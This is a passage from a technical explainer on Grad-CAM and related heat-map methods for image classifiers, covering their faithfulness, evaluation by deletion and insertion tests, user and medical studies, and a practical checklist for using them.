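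Grad-CAM nevertheless did better than HiResCAM when Draelos and Carin used the maps to outline objects. With the best threshold for each class and method, mean IoU on ResNet-34 was 31.8% for Grad-CAM and 29.1% for HiResCAM. On DenseNet-121 the gap was only half a percentage point. They say this is because Grad-CAM tends to expand the marked area beyond what the network used. If a channel responds to a whole dog but the head uses only its response at the dog's face, Grad-CAM colors the whole dog and gets a higher IoU.

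The expanded maps also look more convincing. Crowd workers compared the two methods' maps for 250 image-class pairs without knowing which method had produced which map. For most classes, they more often judged the Grad-CAM map to be larger, smoother and more focused on the object. For sofas, 80% of the answers rated the Grad-CAM map as more focused, and 13% chose the HiResCAM map. A viewer choosing by appearance would therefore often choose the less faithful map.

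The error can also hide a problem with the network. In one photograph of a potted plant, Grad-CAM marked only the plant, while HiResCAM showed that the network had also used other parts of the picture. Sometimes the error suggests a problem that isn't there. In chest CT scans with lung findings, HiResCAM marked the lungs, whereas Grad-CAM marked the heart and the body wall. A doctor reading the Grad-CAM map could mistakenly conclude that the network had examined the wrong organ.

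### Averaging as a projection

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues showed in 2026 how the loss from averaging can be measured. They arrange the gradients in a matrix $G$ with one row for each of the $N$ positions and one column for each channel. Averaging replaces every number in a column by the column's mean, which gives

$$W_{\text{GC}} = \frac{1}{N}\,\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^T G,$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. In geometry, this is a projection onto a uniform spatial pattern. It keeps the part of each column that is equal at all positions and discards the rest. In the first example above, the column (2, 0, 0, 2) becomes (1, 1, 1, 1).

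The discarded part matters when activations change. Raising the top-right activation by 1 leaves the score in that example unchanged, but the averaged weights predict a rise of 1. For a small change $\Delta A$ in the activations, the difference between the change predicted by $G$ and the change predicted by any other set of weights $W$ is at most

$$\lVert G - W \rVert \, \lVert \Delta A \rVert,$$

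where the double bars denote the square root of the sum of squares.

A rank-one weighting combines a single spatial pattern with one number per channel. Grad-CAM's weighting has rank one, and its spatial pattern is always uniform. Singular value decomposition finds a rank-one weighting $W$ that minimizes $\lVert G - W \rVert$. Grad-CAM reaches this minimum only if a uniform pattern is optimal, as it is with average pooling.

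On real images, the best single pattern captured only 30 to 35% of the squared size of the gradients, so Grad-CAM, which also uses a single pattern, can't have captured more. The two networks in the study were EfficientNets, which end in average pooling, but Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues took the maps from before the last activation function, where the gradients still varied between positions. Taking the maps from a slightly earlier point in a network can therefore break Grad-CAM's exact agreement with CAM.

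The proof concerns the largest error that a small change could cause. It doesn't give the error on a particular photograph or predict which map will locate an object best. HiResCAM uses $G$ itself, so its error is zero, but on brain scans it put less of its map on the tumor than a method that kept only the leading patterns. The share of the map inside the tumor was 2.02 times that of a uniform map for HiResCAM, 2.19 times for the other method and 1.65 times for Grad-CAM.

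### A network that can't see part of the image

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built a network whose output could not depend on a known part of the image. They modified VGG-16 so that its last convolutional layer produced 256 feature maps of 14×14, then permanently set to zero every weight in the first fully connected layer linked to the lower nine rows of those maps. The upper five rows still receive some information from pixels below the corresponding part of the image, so the researchers traced the connections back to find which pixels had no path to the output. These were the bottom 54 rows of pixels, or 24% of the image.

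After training on ImageNet, the network had a top-5 accuracy of 87.0%, compared with 90.4% for the same design without the barrier, so it was still a reasonably good classifier. Any brightness in the bottom 54 rows of its maps had to be an error.

They prepared two sets of 100 test images, each with one animal in the visible part and another of the same class in the unseen part. One set joined pieces of two ImageNet photographs, and the other used generated pictures of one animal on top of another. For each map, they divided the norm (the square root of the sum of squares) of the values in the unseen part by the norm of the whole map. For Grad-CAM, this ratio averaged 22.7% on the joined photographs and 21.6% on the generated pictures. A uniform map would score 49%, so Grad-CAM favored the visible part. Because the ratio uses square roots, a map at 22.7% has about 5% of its sum of squares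 in the unseen part.

The cause is the same as in the first small example. A channel that responds to fur gets a positive weight because the upper animal's fur raises the class score. The lower animal activates the same channel, and Grad-CAM applies the same weight there. The figures show that this error can remain after training in a realistic network, but not how large it is in an ordinary VGG-16, because the test images are a hard case in which both animals match the class, and a network without a barrier may use its positions more evenly.

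Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved a result for a much simpler network with random weights, one convolutional layer and a linear head that can't see the lower half of the image. If there are more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value at any position is at least

$$C\,\frac{V-20}{\sqrt{V}}\,\lVert m \rVert,$$

where $V$ is the number of filters, $m$ is the patch of the image at that position, and $C$ depends on the network's dimensions and the scale of its weights. A positive expectation is not surprising by itself, since the final ReLU removes all negative values. The more telling point is that the bound depends on the brightness of the patch but not on whether the head can see it.

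HiResCAM scored zero in the experiment because the gradients behind the barrier are zero. But its map was blank over the bottom 61% of the image, when only 24% of the image could not affect the output. The other 37% could affect it through cells above the barrier, and the map could not show this influence. HiResCAM's guarantee covers only the cells in the grid, not the pixels beneath them.

### From the grid to the pixels

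Zhang and Günther tested how well cells in the last grid match the pixels beneath them. They chose one cell and used gradients to change the photograph in small steps that moved the cell's activations toward zero. They took the pixels that changed most to be the ones with the most influence on the cell.

In ResNet-101's 7×7 grid for a photograph of a bear, some cells depended mainly on a small part such as the head or an ear, while others depended on much of the body and the background. In a relatively shallow face recognition network, the cells in the top row responded roughly to the image areas they covered, but in deeper networks they responded to the center of the face. The nose could therefore activate a cell over the forehead, and the map would highlight the forehead even if its weights were perfect.

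Zhang and Günther conclude that enlarged maps are unreliable for deep networks. But their evidence here is a few pictures, and the easiest way to turn off a cell may not involve the pixels that activated it. In earlier measurements, influence was also usually concentrated near the center of a receptive field. The shift may therefore be stronger in some networks than in others, and aligned face images could make it more likely because the same features always appear in the same places.

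Their own method avoids the enlargement by applying the same procedure to the class score. It changes the photograph step by step, then blurs the size of each pixel's change to produce the map. This takes up to 500 passes through the network, so it is much slower than Grad-CAM.

### Other ways of weighting the feature maps

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested several of the many proposed replacements for the average gradient on the network with the barrier. The last two columns give the ratio for the unseen part, so lower values are better.

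| Method | How it weights a feature map | Joined photographs (%) | Generated pictures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Average gradient | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | Average of positive gradients, adjusted by higher derivatives | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| XGrad-CAM | Average gradient, counting active positions more | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Score-CAM | Class score when the feature map masks the image | 19.9 | 18.5 |
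| Ablation-CAM | Relative fall in the score when the feature map is set to zero | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Opti-CAM | Weights chosen to maximize the masked image's score | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Eigen-CAM | Main pattern in the activations, without a class | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| HiResCAM | Separate gradient at each position | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Grad-CAM++ was designed for photographs that contain several objects of the same class. Like Score-CAM, Ablation-CAM avoids gradients but needs an additional run of the network for each channel. In the example with two hidden units, removing the first channel lowers the class score by 3 and removing the second raises it by 6. Ablation-CAM's weights of 1 and −2 are proportional to these effects, while Grad-CAM's weights of 3 and −3 are equal in size, even though the second channel has twice the effect.

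Ablation-CAM still gives each channel a single weight, so it cannot correct the relative brightness of positions within a channel. In the first small example, the weight is 1 and the two top cells are again equally bright, as they would be with any other single weight. In the second example, Ablation-CAM does avoid the blank map, because removing the channel lowers the score from 6 to 0.

LayerCAM keeps a separate weight at each position and uses only positive gradients. It gives the correct map in both small examples, and its map would stay dark behind the barrier because the gradients there are zero. However, it leaves out evidence against the class. Finer-CAM changes the target instead of the weighting, so it doesn't solve the problem of position.

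Khadka, Kacker and colleagues (2026), in *DD-CAM*, ask which feature maps are enough to keep the prediction. They borrow a search procedure from software testing and use it to remove groups of feature maps as long as the predicted class stays the same. The search stops when removing any one of the remaining feature maps would change the prediction. The heatmap combines those that remain, weighting each by how far the score falls without it. They report that this method beat seven others in 15 of 18 comparisons of faithfulness.

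The resulting maps are less cluttered, but they can leave out evidence that the network used. If a cat's ears and its stripes would each be enough for the prediction, the procedure may keep only the ears. There can also be several minimal sets, and the method shows just one. The map therefore shows parts of the image that would have been sufficient for the prediction, rather than everything that contributed to the score.

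### Deletion and insertion tests

Most studies now measure faithfulness with deletion and insertion tests. Deletion removes pixels from the photograph, starting with those brightest in the map, and records the class probability after each step. If the map is faithful, the probability should fall quickly, so a smaller area under the probability curve is better. Insertion starts from a blank or blurred image and restores pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better.

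Suppose an image has four regions and the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9. Removing the regions one at a time in one map's order gives probabilities of 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, while another map's order gives 0.8, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The areas under the probability curves are 0.275 and 0.55, so the first map does better. The test needs no hand-drawn boxes, and a map can score well for marking the sofa if the network relied on it.

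Three studies from 2026 used these tests to compare Grad-CAM with methods that keep a separate weight at each position. Results are comparable only within a row.

| Images and network | Deletion, Grad-CAM | Deletion, separate weights | Insertion, Grad-CAM | Insertion, separate weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans, EfficientNet-B1 | 0.465 | 0.442 | 0.823 | 0.840 |
| VOC photographs, EfficientNet-B0 | 0.361 | 0.341 | 0.837 | 0.854 |
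| Frontal and profile faces, IResNet101 | 0.749 | 0.593 | 0.852 | 0.944 |
| Breast MRI, transformer | 0.336 | 0.417 | 0.637 | 0.583 |

The first two rows come from Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues, who tested 180 images of each kind. HiResCAM had a small advantage on average, but its median deletion score on the brain scans was slightly worse than Grad-CAM's. Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM did worse than Grad-CAM on both tests for both kinds of image, although LayerCAM is meant for shallower layers than the one used here.

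The gap is much larger in the third row, from Zhang and Günther. They removed pixels from one of two face images and measured how often the network still correctly judged whether both showed the same person. These networks flatten the last feature maps instead of averaging them, so each position has its own weights. Averaging the gradients should therefore do the most harm here. The variant with separate weights beat Grad-CAM in all 48 comparisons, which covered three networks, eight sets of image pairs and both tests.

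The last row reverses the order. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) used a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as malignant, benign or without a lesion. HiResCAM's guarantee does not cover such a network, so the result doesn't contradict the proof. The result also comes from a single network with 57% accuracy, and it is unclear whether stronger models would give the same order.

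Poolpol and colleagues' main finding is about the deletion test itself. They tried four ways of deleting a patch. Three replaced it with a fixed intensity: very dark, very bright, or the lowest value in the scan. The fourth, attention masking, excluded the patch from the transformer's calculations. The table gives deletion scores, where lower is better. Gradient attention rollout is a method for transformers that follows attention through the layers.

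| Order of removal | Very dark | Lowest value | Very bright | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With very dark patches, all the methods score about the same as a random order, and HiResCAM scores slightly worse. The dark patches probably disrupt the network so much that their order hardly matters. With attention masking, every method in the table clearly beats the random order. Poolpol and colleagues consider attention masking the most principled option, but convolutional networks have no direct equivalent because their filters need a number at every position.

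The ranking also depends on how much of the image the test removes. On ImageNet, Zhang and Günther used a version of deletion designed to reduce such artifacts, in which higher scores are better. Their method scored 0.425 and Grad-CAM 0.267 with 10% of the pixels removed, but with 50% removed their method scored 2.17 and Grad-CAM 2.26. A method can therefore be better than another at finding the most important pixels but worse at finding the rest.

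Deletion and insertion scores can conflict for the same map. On brain scans, the version of Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues' method that combines two layers had the best insertion score of all the methods tested, 0.847, but a worse deletion score than Grad-CAM, 0.510 against 0.465. They suggest that deletion guided by its detailed maps removes scattered pixels, which damages the image less than removing one solid patch. They also trust deletion less on medical scans, because the altered scans look nothing like the training images. Both explanations are plausible, but they proposed them after seeing the result, and insertion also relies on artificial images.

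Eshghi and colleagues call evaluation a persistent source of disagreement in this field. A difference of two or three hundredths on one of these tests is weak evidence that one map is more faithful than another, especially if the maps' ranking changes with the replacement value. The consistent results on faces are stronger evidence, and they match what the formulas predict for networks that weight each position separately.

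## Using the maps to judge and correct a classifier

Selvaraju and colleagues wanted Grad-CAM to help people decide how far to trust a classifier and to help developers find out what is wrong with one. They tested the first use with paid online workers and illustrated the second with a network that told doctors from nurses. The figures below come from the 2017 conference version, not the December 2019 revision.

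### What viewers could tell from the pictures

For the first study, Selvaraju and colleagues took photographs from Pascal VOC 2007 that contained exactly two kinds of object. They used each of four methods to make one visualization per class, then asked 43 workers which class each visualization showed. There were 90 visualizations per method, and each received nine answers. Workers answered correctly 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM, compared with 44.44% with guided backpropagation.

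A method whose picture looked the same for both classes would score about 50%, because viewers who always named the more prominent object would be right for one class and wrong for the other. Guided backpropagation scored a little below that, perhaps by chance. Guided Grad-CAM did better, at 61.23%, but viewers still chose the wrong one of the two classes almost four times in ten. Deconvolution scored 53.33% alone and, according to the text, also 61.23% when multiplied by Grad-CAM. Since the text ranks Guided Grad-CAM first, one of the two identical figures is probably a misprint.

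The second study tested whether the pictures help people recognize the better of two networks. On this dataset, VGG-16 had a mean average precision of 79.09% and AlexNet 69.20%. Selvaraju and colleagues kept only photographs that both networks classified correctly, so the networks' predictions gave no reason to prefer either. Fifty-four workers saw one picture from each network and rated the networks' relative reliability from −2 to +2, where +2 meant that VGG-16 was clearly more reliable. The average rating was 1.00 with guided backpropagation and 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM.

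Selvaraju and colleagues concluded that their pictures help users place trust in the network that generalizes better. I find this less convincing than the first result. VGG-16 scored a full point with guided backpropagation alone, although that method's picture barely depends on the layers that produce the class score. The workers may simply have preferred VGG-16's pictures because they looked cleaner. A study with one pair of networks can't distinguish that preference from a judgment of reliability. That would require a second pair in which the less accurate network produced the better-looking pictures.

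Both studies also tested Guided Grad-CAM, which later failed the randomization tests, and not the plain Grad-CAM map that most people now use.

### The doctor and nurse classifier

For the second use, Selvaraju and colleagues took a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet and trained it further to distinguish doctors from nurses. The training images were the top 250 results for each word from an image search engine. The network did well on validation images from the same search engine but reached only 82% accuracy at test time.

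The Grad-CAM maps marked people's faces and hair. The network had misclassified several female doctors as nurses and several male nurses as doctors. Selvaraju and colleagues then counted the people in the search results and found that 78% of the doctor images showed men and 93% of the nurse images showed women. A rule that used gender alone would therefore have been right for 85.5% of the training images. The validation images came from the same source, so testing on them could not reveal the gender bias.

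They added female doctors and male nurses to the training set, kept the number of images per class the same, and retrained the network. The retrained network reached 90% on a more balanced test set, though they do not say whether the earlier 82% comes from the same images. In the published examples, its maps marked a doctor's white coat and stethoscope and a nurse's short sleeves.

The map contributed to this success only by showing that the network relied on the face region. A face can indicate gender or age, and it may come with glasses or a surgical cap. The map could not show which of these the network used. The researchers suggested that it was gender, and the pattern of errors and the count of the search results supported that idea. They could have made both checks without a heat map, though the map may well have prompted them.

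Retraining provided a different kind of evidence, because it changed the suspected cause and measured the effect. If both accuracy figures come from comparable images, the gain suggests that the gender imbalance had been lowering accuracy. But some of the gain could have come from the new photographs themselves, since Selvaraju and colleagues did not train a comparison network on new photographs with the old proportions of men and women. The gain also does not prove that the original maps were faithful, because adding female doctors and male nurses could have improved accuracy regardless of what the maps had shown.

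The accuracy figures also limit how much the network can have relied on gender. On a test set with as many women as men in each job, a rule based on gender alone would be right half the time. If the first test set was similarly balanced, a network that scored 82% must have used other evidence as well, so the maps highlighting faces and hair showed only part of the evidence it used.

### A photograph labeled "airliner"

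An adversarial image is one altered, usually too slightly for people to notice, so that a network misclassifies it. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a boxer dog and a tiger cat until VGG-16 classified it as an airliner with a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer" fell from 0.40 to about $10^{-20}$, and the probability of "tiger cat" from 0.1 to about $10^{-16}$. The Grad-CAM maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still marked the dog and the cat, which the researchers took as a sign that Grad-CAM is robust to adversarial noise.

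Grad-CAM is robust in a limited sense. The maps still located the two animals in the altered image, which suggests that channels responding to cats and dogs were still active in the right places. But the network classified the image as "airliner", and the published example has no map for that class. A map for "tiger cat" shows what supports "tiger cat", however unlikely that class is, so it cannot explain why the network chose "airliner".

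The probabilities also show how much the maps leave out. Under the softmax, the difference between two class scores is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities:

$$S_{\text{boxer}} - S_{\text{cat}} = \ln\frac{P_{\text{boxer}}}{P_{\text{cat}}}.$$

Before the alteration, the boxer's score was $\ln(0.40/0.1) \approx 1.4$ higher than the cat's. Afterwards it was about 8.7 lower, based on the exact probabilities of $1.1 \times 10^{-20}$ for the boxer and $6.5 \times 10^{-17}$ for the cat. The boxer's map still marked the dog despite this relative drop of about 10, which scaling the map for display can hide.

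Nie and colleagues got a similar result with their altered panda photograph, but they counted it against guided backpropagation because they were looking at the explanation of the network's new, wrong answer. Their comparison is more useful for judging an explanation. If the map for "airliner" also marked the dog, a user would at least learn that the network's evidence for an airplane lay on an animal.

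One example is also weak evidence about attacks aimed at the map. Poolpol and colleagues cite earlier studies in which imperceptible changes to an image altered saliency maps, the general name for heat maps and pixel-level explanations.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

In the doctor and nurse case, the misleading cue was a face, visible in the images and easy to suspect. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested what happens when the user doesn't know what to look for. They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, with an artificial cue (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) added to the images of one class.

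To confirm that a network had learned the shortcut, they added the cue to images of other classes and measured how often the prediction switched to the class associated with the cue. They called a network defective if the prediction switched more than 85% of the time and normal if it switched less than 10%. They could then compare explanations from networks with a measured reliance on the cue.

The methods were plain gradients, an averaged version called SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. Grad-CAM was not among them. The table gives structural similarities for the hand X-rays with a hospital tag, for which the ideal map marks only the tag.

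| Comparison | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defective network, image with tag, against the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network, image with tag, against the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Defective against normal network, image without tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The first row shows that someone who suspects the tag is influencing the network can look at images containing it and see that the maps mark it. The second row shows a false alarm, because the maps resembled the ideal map nearly as closely when the network ignored the tag. Guided backpropagation had the highest values in both rows, perhaps because a printed tag has sharp edges.

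The third row represents a user who inspects only ordinary images. A high value means that the defective network looks normal, as it did with guided backpropagation. The other values are low, but this doesn't mean the user would find the defect, because noisy maps from two separately trained networks differ anyway, and no map can mark a tag that isn't in the image. All the methods performed poorly with the blurred background, even when the tester knew about the blur.

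Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Only some were warned about possible shortcuts. The median rating for the defective network was 4 without an explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad, whether or not participants had been warned. SmoothGrad made people more hesitant but did not lead them to reject the network. The only group to reject it, with a median of 2, had both a warning and TCAV, which measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user supplies.

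*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, also from 2022, is more optimistic. It proposes a score for how well an explanation method can reveal unknown shortcuts, and according to its subtitle, some methods may be effective. Such experiments can compare networks with and without the shortcut, but a user usually has only one network and no shortcut-free version to compare it with.

These results may apply only partly to Grad-CAM. Like a gradient, it logically cannot mark an absent tag, but its rate of false alarms could be quite different because its map does not reproduce edges and depends more strongly on the head.

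### Chest X-rays and the people who read them

In medicine, these maps could help a doctor notice when a network has relied on the wrong part of an image. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, compared seven methods with radiologists at locating ten findings. Two radiologists outlined each finding, and a separate group of three provided the human benchmark. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but its brightest point hit the finding 29.4% less often than the point chosen by the radiologists. The gap was largest for findings that were small, had complex shapes or appeared in several places.

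An accurate classifier can still have poor maps. The network recognized support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, with an AUROC of 0.969, meaning that a randomly chosen image with a device had a 96.9% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen image without one. Yet Grad-CAM's peak lay on the device in only 35.7% of cases. The map's grid may be too coarse to locate a thin tube, or the network may have used something else in the image. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to know whether the mismatch comes from the network or the map.

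They also found that Grad-CAM located findings better when the network was more confident. A map could therefore seem to warn of errors while adding nothing to the confidence score. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) examined this possibility in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* They trained a DenseNet-121 and a transformer on X-rays from one American hospital, then tested them at that hospital, at Stanford, and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions about whether a finding was present, and between 47% and 66% of its positive decisions were wrong.

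For each decision they measured how far the map concentrated on the chest. If the chest fills half the image and contains 80% of the map's total brightness, the value is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, while a uniform map has a value of 1. They then tested how well this value separated correct positive decisions from wrong ones, again with an AUROC, where 0.5 means no better than guessing. The results for DenseNet-121 with Grad-CAM were:

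| Hospital | Concentration on the chest | Network's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

When Chapagai and colleagues added the map's value to an error detector based on confidence, they could rule out a gain of more than 0.011 at any hospital, for either network. In Hanoi the addition made the DenseNet-121 detector worse. The detector treated concentrated maps as a sign of error because predictions with more concentrated maps had been wrong slightly more often at the training hospital, but in Hanoi such predictions were wrong less often.

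The maps depended on what the network had learned. After the researchers randomized DenseNet-121's head, the new maps had an average rank correlation of only 0.030 with the originals. Passing this check did not make the maps useful for catching errors. Chapagai and colleagues point out that with global average pooling, the class activation map is a rearrangement of the class score, so it is not independent evidence about the decision.

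Their measure is crude, though, because it would flag a map centered on a label in the corner but not one that marked the wrong lung. A radiologist might see things in a map that this measure misses, so studies with human readers are important.

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, gave 54 students and 40 qualified radiographers X-rays of arms and hands. Participants made a diagnosis, saw a Grad-CAM map, and could then change their diagnosis. They later saw the network's diagnosis and its confidence too. The study deliberately used a poor network, which was correct on 12 of the 21 examinations. The feedback improved accuracy except when the network was wrong and, among students, when the X-ray showed an abnormality, which are the cases where a safeguard matters most. Participants' trust in the system fell during the study, which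 was reasonable given the network's accuracy.

*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a much more favorable result. Three radiologists read 912 images, and their accuracy rose from 96.7% without Grad-CAM maps to 99.9% with them, while reading time fell by about a quarter. But they always read the images without the maps first, and a second look at the same scan is likely to be faster and may be more accurate even without a map. A fair comparison would vary the order or include a second reading without the maps.

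Reviews of such studies are positive on balance. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that explanations raised clinicians' trust in 24 of 33 assessments and that diagnostic performance improved in 23 of 34 studies. Some of these studies compare a doctor working alone with a doctor who sees both a prediction and an explanation, so the prediction could account for the improvement. More trust is also desirable only if the network is reliable. Chapagai and colleagues cite a randomized study in which a systematically biased model made clinicians' decisions worse and explanations did not offset the harm.

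People's tendency to defer too readily to a computer, called automation bias, depends on who they are and what they are doing. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found this bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on realistic tasks. Other studies of experts on realistic tasks did find the bias, but their evidence for it was much weaker. Results from paid online workers, including those in the Grad-CAM studies, may therefore be a poor guide to how radiologists behave.

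Researchers often treat a plausible map as proof. *Browser-Based Multi-Cancer Classification Framework Using Depthwise Separable Convolutions for Precision Diagnostics* reports a mean IoU of only 0.08 between Grad-CAM maps and the lesions that experts had outlined, yet describes this as alignment with "clinically informative zones". Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *AgroVisNet*, cite Grad-CAM maps as evidence that their plant disease classifier relies on damaged parts of leaves rather than the background. That may be true, but replacing the backgrounds would test it more directly.

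### A working procedure

The following steps go from cheap checks to expensive ones. The doctor and nurse classifier serves as the example.

1. Compare maps for several classes. Include the predicted class, the correct one if it is known, and one that is clearly absent. If all the maps mark the same region, they probably show where the network is active and not why it preferred one class. For a choice between two classes, use the difference between their scores as the target, here "nurse" minus "doctor".

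2. Randomize the head and compute the maps again. They should change clearly, and the similarity between maps of different photographs gives a baseline for how much. If they don't change, stop using the method on this network.

3. Cover the highlighted region and measure how far the target score falls. Then cover a region of the same size elsewhere, such as the coat instead of the face. Repeat this with different fillings, for example a blur and an average color. Innani, You and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, call this a test of causal validity and keep it separate from whether an expert finds the explanation medically meaningful. A hospital tag can pass the first test and fail the second.

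4. Change the data and retrain. Write down the expected result beforehand: if gender was the shortcut, accuracy should rise most for female doctors and male nurses. Train a comparison network on equally many new photographs with the old proportions of men and women, and test both networks on the same balanced images. Report the accuracy for each of the four groups, since a higher overall figure can hide a group for which the network got worse.
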